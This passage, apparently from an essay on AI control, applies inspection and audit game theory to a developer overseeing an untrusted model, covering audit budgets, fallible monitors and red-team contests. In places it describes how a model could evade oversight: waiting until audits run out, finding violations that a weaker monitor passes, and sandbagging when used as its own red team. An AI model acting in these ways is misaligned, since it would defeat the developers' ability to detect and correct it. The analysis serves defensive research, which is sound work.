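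Knowing an adversary's plans can be valuable in other inspection games. In *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, McCann and Dahan study a zero-sum game in which a smuggler hides several items of different value at once in places with limited room, and the inspector is unsure what the smuggler has. In a case study of seaports, they estimate that less uncertainty about drug shipments could raise the value of annual seizures in California by up to $20.04 million.

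### Tasks of unequal value

Apart from the audits, every period in Dresher's game is the same for the model. In real tasks, a flaw in a login system can do more harm than one in a help page. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a one-time choice between unequal targets. In its main example, a hospital wants to stop employees from looking at patient records without a good reason. The hospital can audit one of several targets, and the employee attacks one.

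The hospital also chooses a punishment level *x* between 0 and 1. If it audits a target with probability *p*, the payoffs from an attack there are:

hospital: *p* × (payoff if audited) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if missed) − *a* × *x*

employee: *p* × (payoff if audited − *x*) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if missed)

The term *a* × *x* is the hospital's loss from harsh punishment, such as a fearful workplace, which it bears whether or not it catches anyone. The hospital commits to its probabilities and punishment level first, and the employee then picks the best target. For each target, Blocki and colleagues find the hospital's best plan that makes the employee choose it, then take the best of these plans. For a fixed punishment this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Choosing the punishment as well makes the problem much harder, so they developed an efficient method that gets as close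 to the best answer as one likes.

The employee in this game is not fully opposed, because the two sets of payoffs can be unrelated. Against a fully opposed model, punishment is pointless unless it directly benefits the developer, because a punishment that only hurts the developer would be a gain for the model. The developer then sets *x* to 0 and only has to decide where to audit.

Blocki and colleagues show that at the best solution, every target that the hospital audits is as attractive to the attacker as the one it attacks. Targets that would be less attractive even without an audit get none. Suppose that a developer has four tasks, that a missed violation would cost 10, 6, 3 and 1 respectively, and that a caught one costs nothing. With one audit, it might choose among these rules:

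| Rule | Task A (10) | Task B (6) | Task C (3) | Task D (1) | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit all tasks equally | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 7.50 |
| Always audit A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.00 |
| Audit in proportion to the damage | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 5.00 |
| Maximin | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% | 3.75 |

Under the maximin rule, a violation on A or B has an expected loss of 3.75. The rule never audits C or D. A violation on C therefore always succeeds, but it causes a loss of only 3, so a fully opposed model does better on A or B. Auditing C would reduce the audit probability on A and B, where the model can do the most harm.

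With a second audit, the developer should also check C. It audits A, B and C with probabilities of 83, 72 and 44 percent, still ignores D, and caps its expected loss at 1.67. With a third audit, it should also check D, and the cap falls to about 0.63.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) find a similar pattern in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, which studies false claims for benefits or credit. Each claimant is after money and isn't trying to harm the agency, but where several equilibria are possible, the analysis assumes the worst one for the agency. The near-optimal audit plans ignore the least valuable claims and make the other false claims almost equally profitable.

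### Auditors who can check only some tasks

Adding an auditor does not always improve the guarantee. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014) extend their model to several auditors in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*. Each auditor can check at most one target, chosen from a restricted set. For example, managers in some firms review only the people who report to them, while other firms employ separate specialists for financial and privacy violations.

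With the same four tasks and two auditors who can both check everything, the cap is 1.67. If one can check only A and B and the other only C and D, the cap rises to 3.75, the same as with a single auditor who can check everything. The second auditor protects only C and D, which the model would not have attacked anyway. If the developer trains the second auditor to check B as well, the cap falls back to 1.67.

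Blocki and colleagues reduce these limits to a simple test. For any group of auditors, the audit probabilities of the tasks that only its members can check cannot add up to more than the number of auditors in the group. If a plan passes this test for every group, and no probability is above 1, some way of assigning the auditors will achieve it.

The developer still has to coordinate the random draws. In the example with extra training, it can send the auditors to A and B with probability 5/9, to A and C with probability 5/18, and to B and C with probability 1/6. Each task is then audited with its planned probability, and the auditors never go to the same task. If each auditor kept its own probabilities but drew independently, both would sometimes choose B, so the chance of an audit on B would fall from 72 to 63 percent and the cap would rise from 1.67 to 2.22.

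A developer with thousands of outputs can group similar ones instead of treating each as a separate target, as Blocki and colleagues suggest. A hospital, for example, might put celebrities' records in one group and everyone else's in another. Computing a plan is also easier if the game leaves out punishments. In Blocki and colleagues' experiments on a desktop computer, a game with punishments took 81 minutes to solve for 200 targets and 100 auditors. A much larger game without punishments, with 5,000 targets and 1,000 auditors, took 119 minutes.

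### An unknown amount of work

Each of these models covers a different part of the developer's problem. In the audit games of Blocki and colleagues, all the targets are present at once. In Dresher's game, the work arrives over time, but every period offers the adversary the same opportunity. A developer usually faces tasks of unequal value that arrive one after another, and often does not know how many there will be.

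Misjudging the number of periods can make audits less effective. Suppose the developer plans two audits over ten periods, but the work lasts for twenty. A model that waits until the eleventh period succeeds every time. If the work instead stops after five periods, a violation succeeds with probability 0.8, although a developer who had known this could have reduced it to 0.6. The cautious choice is to plan for the longest possible job. If the maximum is twenty periods, the model's chance of success is 0.9 however long the job lasts.

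The developer could instead let the audit budget grow with the length of the job. If it audits each period independently with probability 0.2 and never runs out of audits, the model succeeds with probability 0.8 however long the job is, and gains nothing by counting past audits. The drawback is that the developer can't know in advance how many audits it will need, though the average over twenty periods is four. Von Stengel mentions a fixed overall audit frequency as a possible extension of his model, along with a random number of "suspicious events" in place of a fixed number of periods.

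*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in a hospital's record system. Suspicious requests trigger alerts one at a time, most of them false, and the hospital can audit only a few. The method estimates how many alerts of each type are still to come, using a standard formula for random arrivals, and recalculates the audit probabilities from the remaining budget whenever an alert arrives. The researchers tested it on more than 10 million record accesses, which had produced over 26,000 alerts. Their full system, which also warns some users that an audit may follow, did substantially better than a plan calculated only at the end of the day.

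Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose the type of alert but not its timing, to keep the calculation manageable. This may be reasonable for a hospital employee who cannot see how much of the budget is left. It is less safe for a model that can count audits, because the model could wait for the budget to run down, which is the strategy the inspector guards against in Dresher's game.

All these guarantees also depend on how reliably an audit finds violations. If each of the two audits in ten periods had only a 50 percent chance of finding a violation in the period it checks, a single violation would succeed 90 percent of the time instead of 80.

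## How does a fallible monitor change the game?

A trusted monitor can help the developer make better use of a limited audit budget. It can read every output, which the auditors cannot, and the developer can then audit the outputs that look most suspicious. But the monitor makes two kinds of mistake. It flags honest work with probability α, the *false alarm rate*, and passes violations with probability β, the *non-detection probability*.

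Both terms come from hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics for choosing between two explanations of the same data. The survey by Avenhaus and colleagues presents inspection as an extension of this problem. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) point out in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* that the opponent, rather than nature, determines which explanation is true in an inspection. An opponent that has committed a violation also influences the data.

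### How the budget sets the false alarm rate

A stricter monitor misses fewer violations but flags more honest work. Suppose the developer receives 1,000 outputs and can audit only 50 of them. If nearly all the outputs are honest, nearly all the alarms are false, so the developer has to set the monitor to flag about 5 percent of honest work. The limit on audits therefore fixes the false-alarm rate α, and the developer doesn't have to decide how bad a false alarm is.

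With α fixed, the developer wants β to be as low as possible. Suppose the monitor sorts outputs into three grades:

| Grade | Share of honest work | Share of violations | Ratio of violations to honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Odd | 8% | 30% | 3.75 |
| Alarming | 2% | 30% | 15 |

The developer should start by auditing the outputs with the highest ratio. Auditing every alarming output uses 2 of the 5 percentage points allowed for false alarms and catches 30 percent of violations. With the other 3 points, the developer can audit three in eight of the odd outputs, which catches another 11 percent. The total is 41 percent, and no other rule with the same false alarm rate catches more. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The lemma holds because any other rule swaps some outputs with a high ratio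 for outputs with a lower one.

If the developer ignored the monitor and audited 5 percent of outputs at random, it would catch 5 percent of violations, so β would be 1 − α. Random auditing is therefore the special case of a monitor that carries no information.

The lemma assumes that the developer knows the column for violations. An untrusted model can change that column by committing a different violation. The best test and the best violation then depend on each other, so the developer's problem is again a game.

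### Twelve months of nuclear accounts

Statisticians worked this problem out in most detail for nuclear plants, where international inspectors check that nobody diverts material to weapons. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) describes the method. The inspector takes the stock at the start of a period, adds the net flow into the plant and subtracts the stock at the end. The result, called the "material unaccounted for", would be zero if nothing had gone missing and every measurement were exact. Measurements are never exact, so the inspector raises an alarm only if the figure exceeds a threshold.

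Suppose that the measurement error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A false alarm rate of 5 percent puts the threshold at 1.645. If the plant's operator removes 4 units, the figure will average 4, and the inspector detects the loss with probability

Φ(4 − 1.645) = 0.99,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Now let the accounts run for twelve months, with an independent error of the same size in each month, while the operator still wants 4 units in total. An inspector who knew that all 4 would go in March could test March alone and detect the loss with probability 0.99. But the operator chooses the months. Here are three tests, each with a false alarm rate of 5 percent over the year, and their chances of detecting two different plans:

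| Test | 4 units in March | A third of a unit every month |
|---|---|---|
| March only | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Each month separately | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| The year's total | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The March test is worse than it looks here, because an operator who takes everything in June has only a 0.05 chance of being detected. Testing each month separately is more robust, but twelve tests give twelve chances of a false alarm, so the inspector has to raise the monthly threshold to 2.63, which small monthly losses rarely reach.

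The error in the year's total is the sum of the twelve errors, so its standard deviation is √12, or about 3.46. The detection probability is Φ(4/√12 − 1.645) = 0.31. This is guaranteed however the 4 units are divided, because the test uses only their sum.

No other test guarantees more. Suppose the inspector somehow learned that the operator would take *m*₁ in the first month, *m*₂ in the second and so on. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test weights each month by the amount taken in it, and detects the loss with probability

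Φ(√(*m*₁² + *m*₂² + … + *m*₁₂²) − 1.645).

The sum of squares is 16 if the operator takes everything in one month. It is lowest, at 16/12, if the operator takes the same amount every month, which again gives a detection probability of 0.31. The best test against equal amounts weights every month equally, so it is the test on the total. The equal split and the test on the total are therefore an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in which the inspector's payoff is the probability of detection.

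Under a theorem in Avenhaus and Zamir, the inspector should still test the total when normally distributed errors have different variances or depend on each other. If the errors are independent, the operator takes an amount each month in proportion to the variance of that month's error, so it takes more when measurements are less accurate.

The figure of 0.31 depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. In real accounts, one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. A mistake in measuring it raises one monthly figure and lowers the next by the same amount, so it cancels out of the total. If all the error came from stocktaking and each monthly figure had a standard deviation of 1, the total could also have a standard deviation of 1. The inspector would then detect the loss with probability 0.99, however the operator spread it.

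### Two games in one

The accounts took it for granted that the operator would steal and that the inspector would accept false alarms 5 percent of the time. Avenhaus and Zamir also let the two players make these decisions. Here is a game of their kind between a developer and a model, with the developer's payoff first:

| | Model works honestly | Model violates |
|---|---|---|
| **No alarm** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
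| **Alarm** | −0.1, −0.2 | −0.5, −1 |

This game is not zero-sum, because both players lose from a false alarm. The developer wastes an audit, and we assume the model's honest work is delayed. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, give the same reason for not using a zero-sum game when false alarms are possible.

Avenhaus and Zamir prove that this game has an equilibrium with a unique false alarm rate (α), non-detection probability (β) and probability of violation. Their central result is that the problem splits into two games. The first is a zero-sum game over β with α held fixed, and its solution gives the inspector's test and the form of the violation. The second, which is not zero-sum, then determines α and the probability of violation.

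The split works because of what the players want once the model has decided to violate. The model's expected payoff is then *M* = β − (1 − β) = 2β − 1. The developer's is *D* = −β − 0.5 × (1 − β) = −0.5 − 0.5β. It follows that

*M* = −4 × *D* − 3,

which has exactly the form that Khan and colleagues' theorem requires for full opposition. The developer wants β to be as low as possible and the model wants it as high as possible. False alarms don't disturb this, because they happen only when the model is honest, and their rate depends on the test alone.

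So the developer can treat the model as fully opposed when choosing the test, even if the model isn't hostile to the developer. A thief who wants to sell the material and a saboteur who wants to ruin the plant would both take the same amount every month, because both want to avoid detection. This seems to me the best argument in the inspection literature for assuming full opposition, because it assumes almost nothing else about the opponent.

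The same assumption leads to poor recommendations for the rest of the game. A fully opposed model would gain 0.5 from a violation even if the developer caught it, and at most 0.1 from honest work, so it would always violate. The developer's best response would be to raise an alarm at every output, which would make the monitor pointless. Avenhaus and Zamir find an equilibrium of this kind in one version of their game, where a violation and an alarm are both certain, and set it aside as an uninteresting case of open conflict.

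### What the second game settles

Suppose that the developer's monitor has the same error rates as the accountant's test on the year's total. With α at 5 percent, it misses 69 percent of violations. The model in the table then expects to gain 0.38 from violating and to lose 0.01 from honest work, so it violates. To find the false alarm rate at which the model is indifferent, write *g* for its gain from an undetected violation, *c* for its loss if caught and *f* for its loss from a false alarm. The condition is

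β × *g* − (1 − β) × *c* = −*f* × α.

With the payoffs in the table, this holds at the equilibrium error rates, where α is about 13 percent and β is about 49 percent.

The model must also violate just often enough to make a 13 percent false-alarm rate the developer's best choice. At that point, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point lowers the miss rate by about 1.9 points. Catching a violation instead of missing it raises the developer's payoff by 0.5, and each false alarm lowers it by 0.1. These balance when the model violates with a probability of about 10 percent.

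The error rates therefore depend on the model's payoffs, and how often the model commits a violation depends on the developer's payoffs. If the developer's loss from a false alarm is halved, α and β stay the same but the probability of a violation falls to about 5 percent. Avenhaus and Zamir computed a series of two-period examples that show the same pattern. As the inspector's loss from an alarm rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of a violation rose from 6 to 84 percent, but the false alarm rate stayed at 15 or 16 percent and the non-detection probability at about 46 percent.

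Commitment matters only in this second game. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that an inspector can induce the other player to behave legally by credibly announcing the false alarm rate at which that player is indifferent. A slightly higher rate makes honest work strictly better for the model. Commitment doesn't change the choice of test. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspector announces its procedure in advance and still picks the one with the lowest worst-case β for the chosen α.

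A developer with 50 audits for 1,000 outputs can audit only 5 percent of them, not 13 percent. Because its budget fixes the rate, it has only the zero-sum game left to solve, which it can do without knowing the model's payoffs. This is convenient because, as Avenhaus and Krieger note, in many applications one can estimate such payoffs only very roughly or not at all. But a developer that skips the second game will not find out that 5 percent is too low to make honest work the model's better option.

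### When the two games stay separate

The split depends on strong conditions. Avenhaus and Okada require that the payoffs not depend on when or how the violation occurs. Avenhaus and Zamir also assume that the operator fixes its plan at the start, that the inspector raises an alarm only at the end, and that the operator gains nothing by taking less than a critical amount and nothing extra by taking more. Under these conditions, α and β capture everything either player cares about.

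The harm from an AI system will often depend on which violation it commits and how long the violation lasts. A data leak that lasts a month, for example, is worse than one that lasts a day. If the developer and the model weigh these factors differently, their interests are no longer exactly opposed, even after the model has decided to violate.

Avenhaus and Zamir studied a two-period game in which early detection matters. The inspector can raise an alarm after the first period, and the operator can abandon its plan halfway. They could not solve the equations by hand, so they computed equilibria of a simple kind. In one set of examples, they increased the inspector's extra penalty for an early loss twelvefold. The operator then took 32 percent of the material in the first period instead of half. The false alarm rate rose from 8 to 11 percent, but the non-detection probability fell only from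 61 to 60 percent. This is mildly encouraging for using the simpler theory to estimate how well a monitor will perform, but the evidence is narrow because the model has only two periods and assumes normally distributed errors.

### A monitor weaker than the model

The nuclear inspector can rely on the conservation of matter. If 4 units leave the plant, the accounts will be 4 units short on average, whatever the operator does. An AI developer has no similar law linking a program's harmfulness to how suspicious it looks, so a very harmful program might raise little suspicion.

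Adding up a monitor's suspicion scores over many outputs makes sense if the harm takes many steps and each step leaves some trace. If the whole violation is in one output, the scores of the honest outputs only add noise.

A monitor's errors may also be less independent than a stocktaker's, because a language model or a tired reviewer can make the same mistake repeatedly. If the twelve monthly errors in the accounts had a correlation of 0.5, they would reinforce each other in the total, and the chance of detecting the loss would fall from 0.31 to 0.12.

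The biggest difference is that the developer does not know β. Rothenstein and Zamir take both error rates as fixed and given, which is reasonable for a calibrated instrument. A developer can estimate α by running the monitor on work that there is good reason to think is honest. Work from the untrusted model is a doubtful sample, because the model then influences α too. Practice violations give an estimate of β only for similar violations. A model more capable than the monitor may well find violations with a higher β, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

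Suppose that in the developer's tests a violation raises the monitor's score by 2 standard deviations on average. The table shows how often the monitor would catch violations at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, if the model could find violations that raise the score by less:

| Average rise in the score | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 64% |
| 1 standard deviation | 26% |
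| 0.5 standard deviations | 13% |
| None | 5% |
| A fall of 1 standard deviation | 0.4% |

With no rise, the monitor is only as good as random auditing. In the last row it is worse, because violations look more ordinary than honest work. Avenhaus rules this out by assuming that α + β is less than 1. That is a modest assumption for a measuring instrument, but when the monitor faces a deliberate opponent, it means assuming that the opponent can't make violations look as ordinary as honest work.

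A developer could refuse to make any such claim and assume the worst about β too. Its maximin strategy would then be to ignore the monitor and choose all 50 audits at random. This guarantees that it catches 5 percent of violations, whereas using the monitor might have caught 64 percent. To get any guaranteed benefit from the monitor, the developer needs some lower limit on how suspicious a violation must look. Even a fairly weak limit helps. Good evidence that every harmful violation raises the score by at least half a standard deviation would lift the guarantee from 5 to 13 percent.

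Without such evidence, the developer can divide the budget. Spending half its audits on the monitor's alarms and half on work chosen at random catches about 53 percent of violations if the test results hold up, and at least 2.5 percent if the monitor is useless. This is weak insurance, because it gives up 11 percentage points in the good case for 2.5 in the bad one. A better reason to keep some random audits is that they can reveal the monitor's mistakes. Finding a violation in work the monitor had passed is direct evidence that β is higher than it should be, though with so few random audits a rare violation could go unnoticed for a long time.

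## What does a contest between attackers and defenders measure?

A developer that does not know how often its monitor misses violations can ask people to look for violations it misses. In a red-team contest, a *blue team* designs the protocol and a red team attacks it in the role of the untrusted model.

The contest is an attempt to find a protocol's worst case by search. The blue team fixes a protocol *x*, and the red team looks for a best response to it. Let the *safety* *s*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that protocol *x* stops attack *y*. The protocol's guarantee is then

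*g*(*x*) = min over all attacks *y* of *s*(*x*, *y*).

The guarantee is the lowest safety across all attacks. The developer can't calculate it directly, because nobody can list every attack on a realistic protocol. Instead, the red team tries some of the attacks and reports the lowest safety it finds. Untried attacks could lower this figure but not raise it, so it is an upper bound on the guarantee. If an attack succeeds 30 percent of the time, for example, the guarantee is at most 0.70. If the red team finds no successful attack, the guarantee could still be 0.

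*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about image classifiers. It defines a classifier's "obscurity" to an attacker as the gap between the classifier's worst-case loss and the loss that attacker causes. An ordinary test on fresh data gives an estimate that is right on average, but a test by attack tends to make the classifier look safer than it is, by an unknown amount.

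### When the weaker protocol wins

This bias can lead a developer to pick the wrong protocol. Suppose that a red team attacks two protocols, with these results:

| | Lowest safety found | True guarantee | Shortfall of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocol A** | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| **Protocol B** | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The developer sees only the first column of figures, so it chooses B. Its worst-case chance of stopping an attack is then 50 percent, when it could have been 70 percent. Both of the red team's figures are valid upper bounds, but the developer mistakenly compared them as if the red team had come equally close to the worst case each time.

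B leads by 0.10 in the contest, but it is the worse protocol if the red team's shortfall on B exceeds its shortfall on A by more than 0.10. Giving the red team a week on each protocol doesn't rule this out. If A is a simple rule that the red team knows well and B is complicated and new, a week may be enough to get close to A's worst case but not to B's.

The problem grows with the number of protocols in the contest. A protocol can score high because its guarantee is high or because its weaknesses are hard to find, and picking the top scorer from many protocols selects for both. The same happens if a blue team keeps adjusting one protocol until the red team's attacks stop working.

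Uesato and colleagues found a real case of this kind. In the original evaluations, one defended classifier labelled 75 percent of images correctly under attack and another labelled 47 percent correctly. With stronger attacks, they reduced the first classifier's accuracy to below 10 percent. For the second, they reported only that the true figure was below 47 percent. Both figures are upper bounds, so the corrected ranking is also uncertain.

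When a red team finds no weakness in a protocol, it helps to ask whether the test would have revealed one if there had been one. A developer could check this by planting flaws in the protocol and counting how many the red team finds. If it misses most of them, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. If it finds them all, that is encouraging, but only about flaws similar to the planted ones.

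### What 300 clean trials show

Measuring the success rate of even one attack takes many trials. The protocol draws its audits at random and the monitor may be inconsistent, so an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in all 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1 percent, this is about 0.05. If the protocol stops the attack all 300 times, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the attack's success rate is below about 1 percent.

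Medical researchers use the same reasoning for side effects that do not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, says that if none of *n* patients has an adverse event, the upper limit on the event rate is 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. By this rule, ruling out a success rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no successes.

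The limit does not apply to other attacks. Trying 300 different attacks once each does not solve this. Even if the red team draws them at random from a large collection, the result only gives a limit on the average success rate in the collection, and an opponent does not choose at random. If one attack in 10,000 always works and the rest never do, a random sample of 300 misses it 97 percent of the time, but a model that finds it succeeds every time.

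Too few trials per attack can also make a protocol look less safe than it is. Suppose a red team tries 20 attacks 20 times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 15 percent. There is a 75 percent chance that at least one attack will succeed in 30 percent or more of its trials. If the red team reports that result, it will put the protocol's safety at 0.70 or lower, when the true figure against each attack is 0.85. The red team can avoid this error by running its best attack again on new trials and reporting only those results.

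### How game solvers close the gap

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the *double oracle* algorithm, a way to search for best responses and prove when the search is finished. An "oracle" here is a procedure that finds a player's best response.

The earlier game with four tasks shows how the algorithm works. The developer loses 10 if it misses a violation on task A, 6 on B, 3 on C and 1 on D, and it can audit one task. The algorithm starts with a version of the game in which each player has one option, such as auditing A and attacking A. It solves this version, finds each player's best response to the solution from the full list of options, adds any new responses to the game and solves it again.

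| Round | Developer's plan | Model's plan | Range for the game's value (expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audit A | Attack A | 0 to 6 |
| 2 | Audit A | Attack B | 0 to 6 |
| 3 | Audit A 62.5%, B 37.5% | Attack A 37.5%, B 62.5% | 3.75 to 3.75 |

In round 1, the model's best response to an audit of A is to attack B, which costs the developer 6. The developer can therefore cap its loss at 6 by always auditing A. In round 2, the developer's best response to an attack on B is to audit B, so the algorithm adds that option. In round 3, neither player can do better with any option on the full list. The most the developer can lose under its own plan now equals the least it can lose against the model's plan, which the minimax theorem shows is possible. The algorithm has found the maximin plan without adding C or D to the small game.

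McMahan and colleagues used this method to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors. In one problem with 328 possible sensor placements, the method took 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, compared with 104.2 seconds for solving the whole game directly. They also proved that it always reaches an equilibrium. Each player has a finite number of options, so at worst the method adds them all and solves the full game. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, because the equilibrium uses all three options.

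Many games are too large to find an exact best response, so *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses approximate ones. In its method, *policy-space response oracles*, each player trains a neural network by trial and error against a mixture of the other player's earlier strategies, then adds the trained network to its own list of strategies.

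They measured the remaining distance from equilibrium by *exploitability*, the total that the players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other stayed put:

exploitability = sum over players of (payoff from a best response − current payoff).

In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the width of the range in the table's last column. It is 6 in the first two rounds and 0 in the third. Calculating it requires exact best responses, so Lanctot and colleagues tested their method on a six-card poker game, which is small enough to compute them.

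Exploitability fell during training and then levelled off. An older training method eventually came closer to equilibrium, but the new methods won more against a fixed set of opponents. This is a warning for red-team contests, because the strategy that does best against a given set of opponents may not do best in the worst case.

In a laser tag game, agents that had trained against one opponent lost 34 percent of their reward on a small map and 72 percent on a larger one when they faced an opponent from a separate run of the same training. Training against a mixture of opponents cut these losses to 5.5 and 15 percent. Similarly, a blue team that has practised against only one red team may have learned mainly how to stop that team.

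### What a human contest lacks

A red team has no complete list of attacks and cannot prove that its best attack is a best response, so the developer has no guaranteed limit on its loss. If the red team in the game with four tasks never thinks of attacking B, the two teams settle on a plan that audits A 77 percent of the time and C 23 percent, with an apparent worst-case loss of 2.31. Neither team sees a way to improve, but an attack on B would cause the developer a loss of 6.

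The end of a human contest is also less informative, because the teams usually stop when they run out of time, money or ideas. The double oracle algorithm stops when the two limits meet or are as close as the user requires.

Many contests have only one round, so the blue team never gets to respond. Repeating the contest helps only if the blue team remembers the earlier attacks. The solver protects against every attack it has found so far by choosing a mixture of defences. A blue team that responds only to the latest attack may reopen an old weakness, and the contest can then cycle, as in matching pennies.

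### The record of defended image classifiers

Image classifiers provide a long public record of contests between attackers and defenders. The attacker changes a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it still labels correctly under attack. Researchers repeatedly overestimated their defences, even though robust accuracy should be much easier to test than AI oversight. A limit on how much each pixel may change defines the possible attacks, anyone can check whether an attack worked, and an automated search for attacks takes little compute.

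In 2018, Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued that anyone who proposes a defence must also attempt an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker designs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the defenders then change the defence, they need a new attack that takes the change into account. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to testing a model on held-out data.

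In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly showed that most papers proposing defences were incorrect, and thought this was in large part because security evaluation is difficult. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one must be carefully fitted to the defence.

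The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences. Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

Testing has improved for image classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every defence with the same set of attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes it, also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, so that designers do not simply fit their defences to the standard test. These attacks have changed the top rankings. One defence has a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent under the standard attacks but 73.10 percent under an adaptive one, which puts it behind a rival at 73.71 percent. The same technique has also lost its lead on the leaderboard for another set of images,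 where its accuracy fell from 44.78 to 42.25 percent, below its rival's 42.66 percent.

These drops are only two or three percentage points, compared with more than 65 in the 2018 case. The standard attacks now seem to come fairly close to the best known attacks on these defences, though not necessarily to the true worst case. Rankings can still depend on which figure people use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 defended classifiers, uses the standard score of 75.28 percent and ranks that classifier as the most robust.

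The defences remain weak. Even the leading classifiers mislabel more than a quarter of the images under attack. They are also less accurate than undefended classifiers on unaltered images. The one Bunzel names labels 93.6 percent of these correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best undefended classifier. A contest between protocols should likewise record how much useful work each one gives up.

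In *Position*, a critical review of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small changes in images as largely unsolved, and expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in language models. There is no natural limit on the possible attacks, people disagree about what counts as success, and human attackers still find worse failures than automated searches do. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

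AI oversight shares most of these difficulties, so red teams will probably fall further short of the worst case there than with images. Where possible, the developer should also look for a lower bound on the guarantee. For image classifiers, researchers can sometimes prove that no change within the limit will alter a label. For random audits, the developer can calculate a lower bound from the audit budget. No such calculation exists for a monitor that reads code, so red teams are most useful there.

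### Can a red team stand in for a different kind of model?

A red team told to do as much damage as possible plays a fully opposed adversary. The real model may have different goals or be worse at finding attacks. The usual reply is that the red team's result bounds the damage such a model could do.

This is true of the protocol's guarantee, which holds whatever the model's aims or skill. Nasr and colleagues reason similarly when they give attackers knowledge of the defence and plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the limits of the attacker. They make an exception for defences that, as in cryptography, would take more computation to break than current technology can supply.

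But a red team reports the lowest safety it found, which may be well above the minimum. That figure is a valid lower bound for a model only if the model cannot find a more damaging attack. In the earlier example, protocol B's score of 0.85 is a valid lower bound for a model less skilled than the red team, but a more skilled model might find the attack that lowers safety to 0.50.

It isn't obvious whether the red team or the deployed model is the more skilled attacker. A red team can usually try an attack, see what happens and try again, while a deployed model may have only one chance. But the model may have far more working time and know its own code better than any tester. Using the untrusted model as the red team would remove the difference in skill, but a hostile model would have a reason to attack badly in the test so that the developer adopts a weak protocol.

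The bound can fail if the red team's aims differ from the AI's, even if the red team is more skilled. A red team trying to crash a system may never examine the quiet copying of data, which a thief would prefer and which could do more damage than any crash the team caused. The developer can reduce this risk by using several red teams with different aims.

The contest should then combine the attacking teams' results task by task. Suppose one team's attack works on 30 percent of tasks and another team's attack works on a different 30 percent. Measured against either team alone, safety would be 0.70, but a model that can tell which attack suits which task would lower it to 0.40. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the same procedure for image classifiers, counting the best attack on each image.

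A valid bound can still be a poor forecast. A protocol with a guarantee of 0.70 might stop a particular thief 99 percent of the time, because the most damaging attacks are useless to that thief.

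## Does the adversary's real motive change the best defence?

A thief and a saboteur may attack different parts of the same job, so a defence built for one can give too little protection to the part the other prefers to attack. In the earlier game with two tasks and one audit, the developer loses 4 from an unaudited violation on task A and 1 from one on task B, and its maximin strategy is to audit A 80 percent of the time. Suppose the model is instead a thief that gains 1 from an undetected theft on A, 4 from one on B, and nothing if caught. It would respond to the developer's strategy by always stealing from B. In the Nash equilibrium of the game against this thief, the developer audits B 80 percent of the time, so the thief gains 0.8 on average from stealing on either task.

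The thief's motive therefore changes the equilibrium plan, but knowing it doesn't reduce the developer's expected loss here. In equilibrium, the thief steals from A 20 percent of the time and from B 80 percent. The developer's expected loss is then 0.8, the same as the cap that the maximin plan guarantees. The equilibrium plan is also riskier, because the expected loss is 3.2 if the developer has misjudged the thief and it steals from A.

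The maximin plan is the same whatever the adversary's motive, so the motive matters only if the developer can gain by departing from that plan.

### When the payoffs differ only in scale

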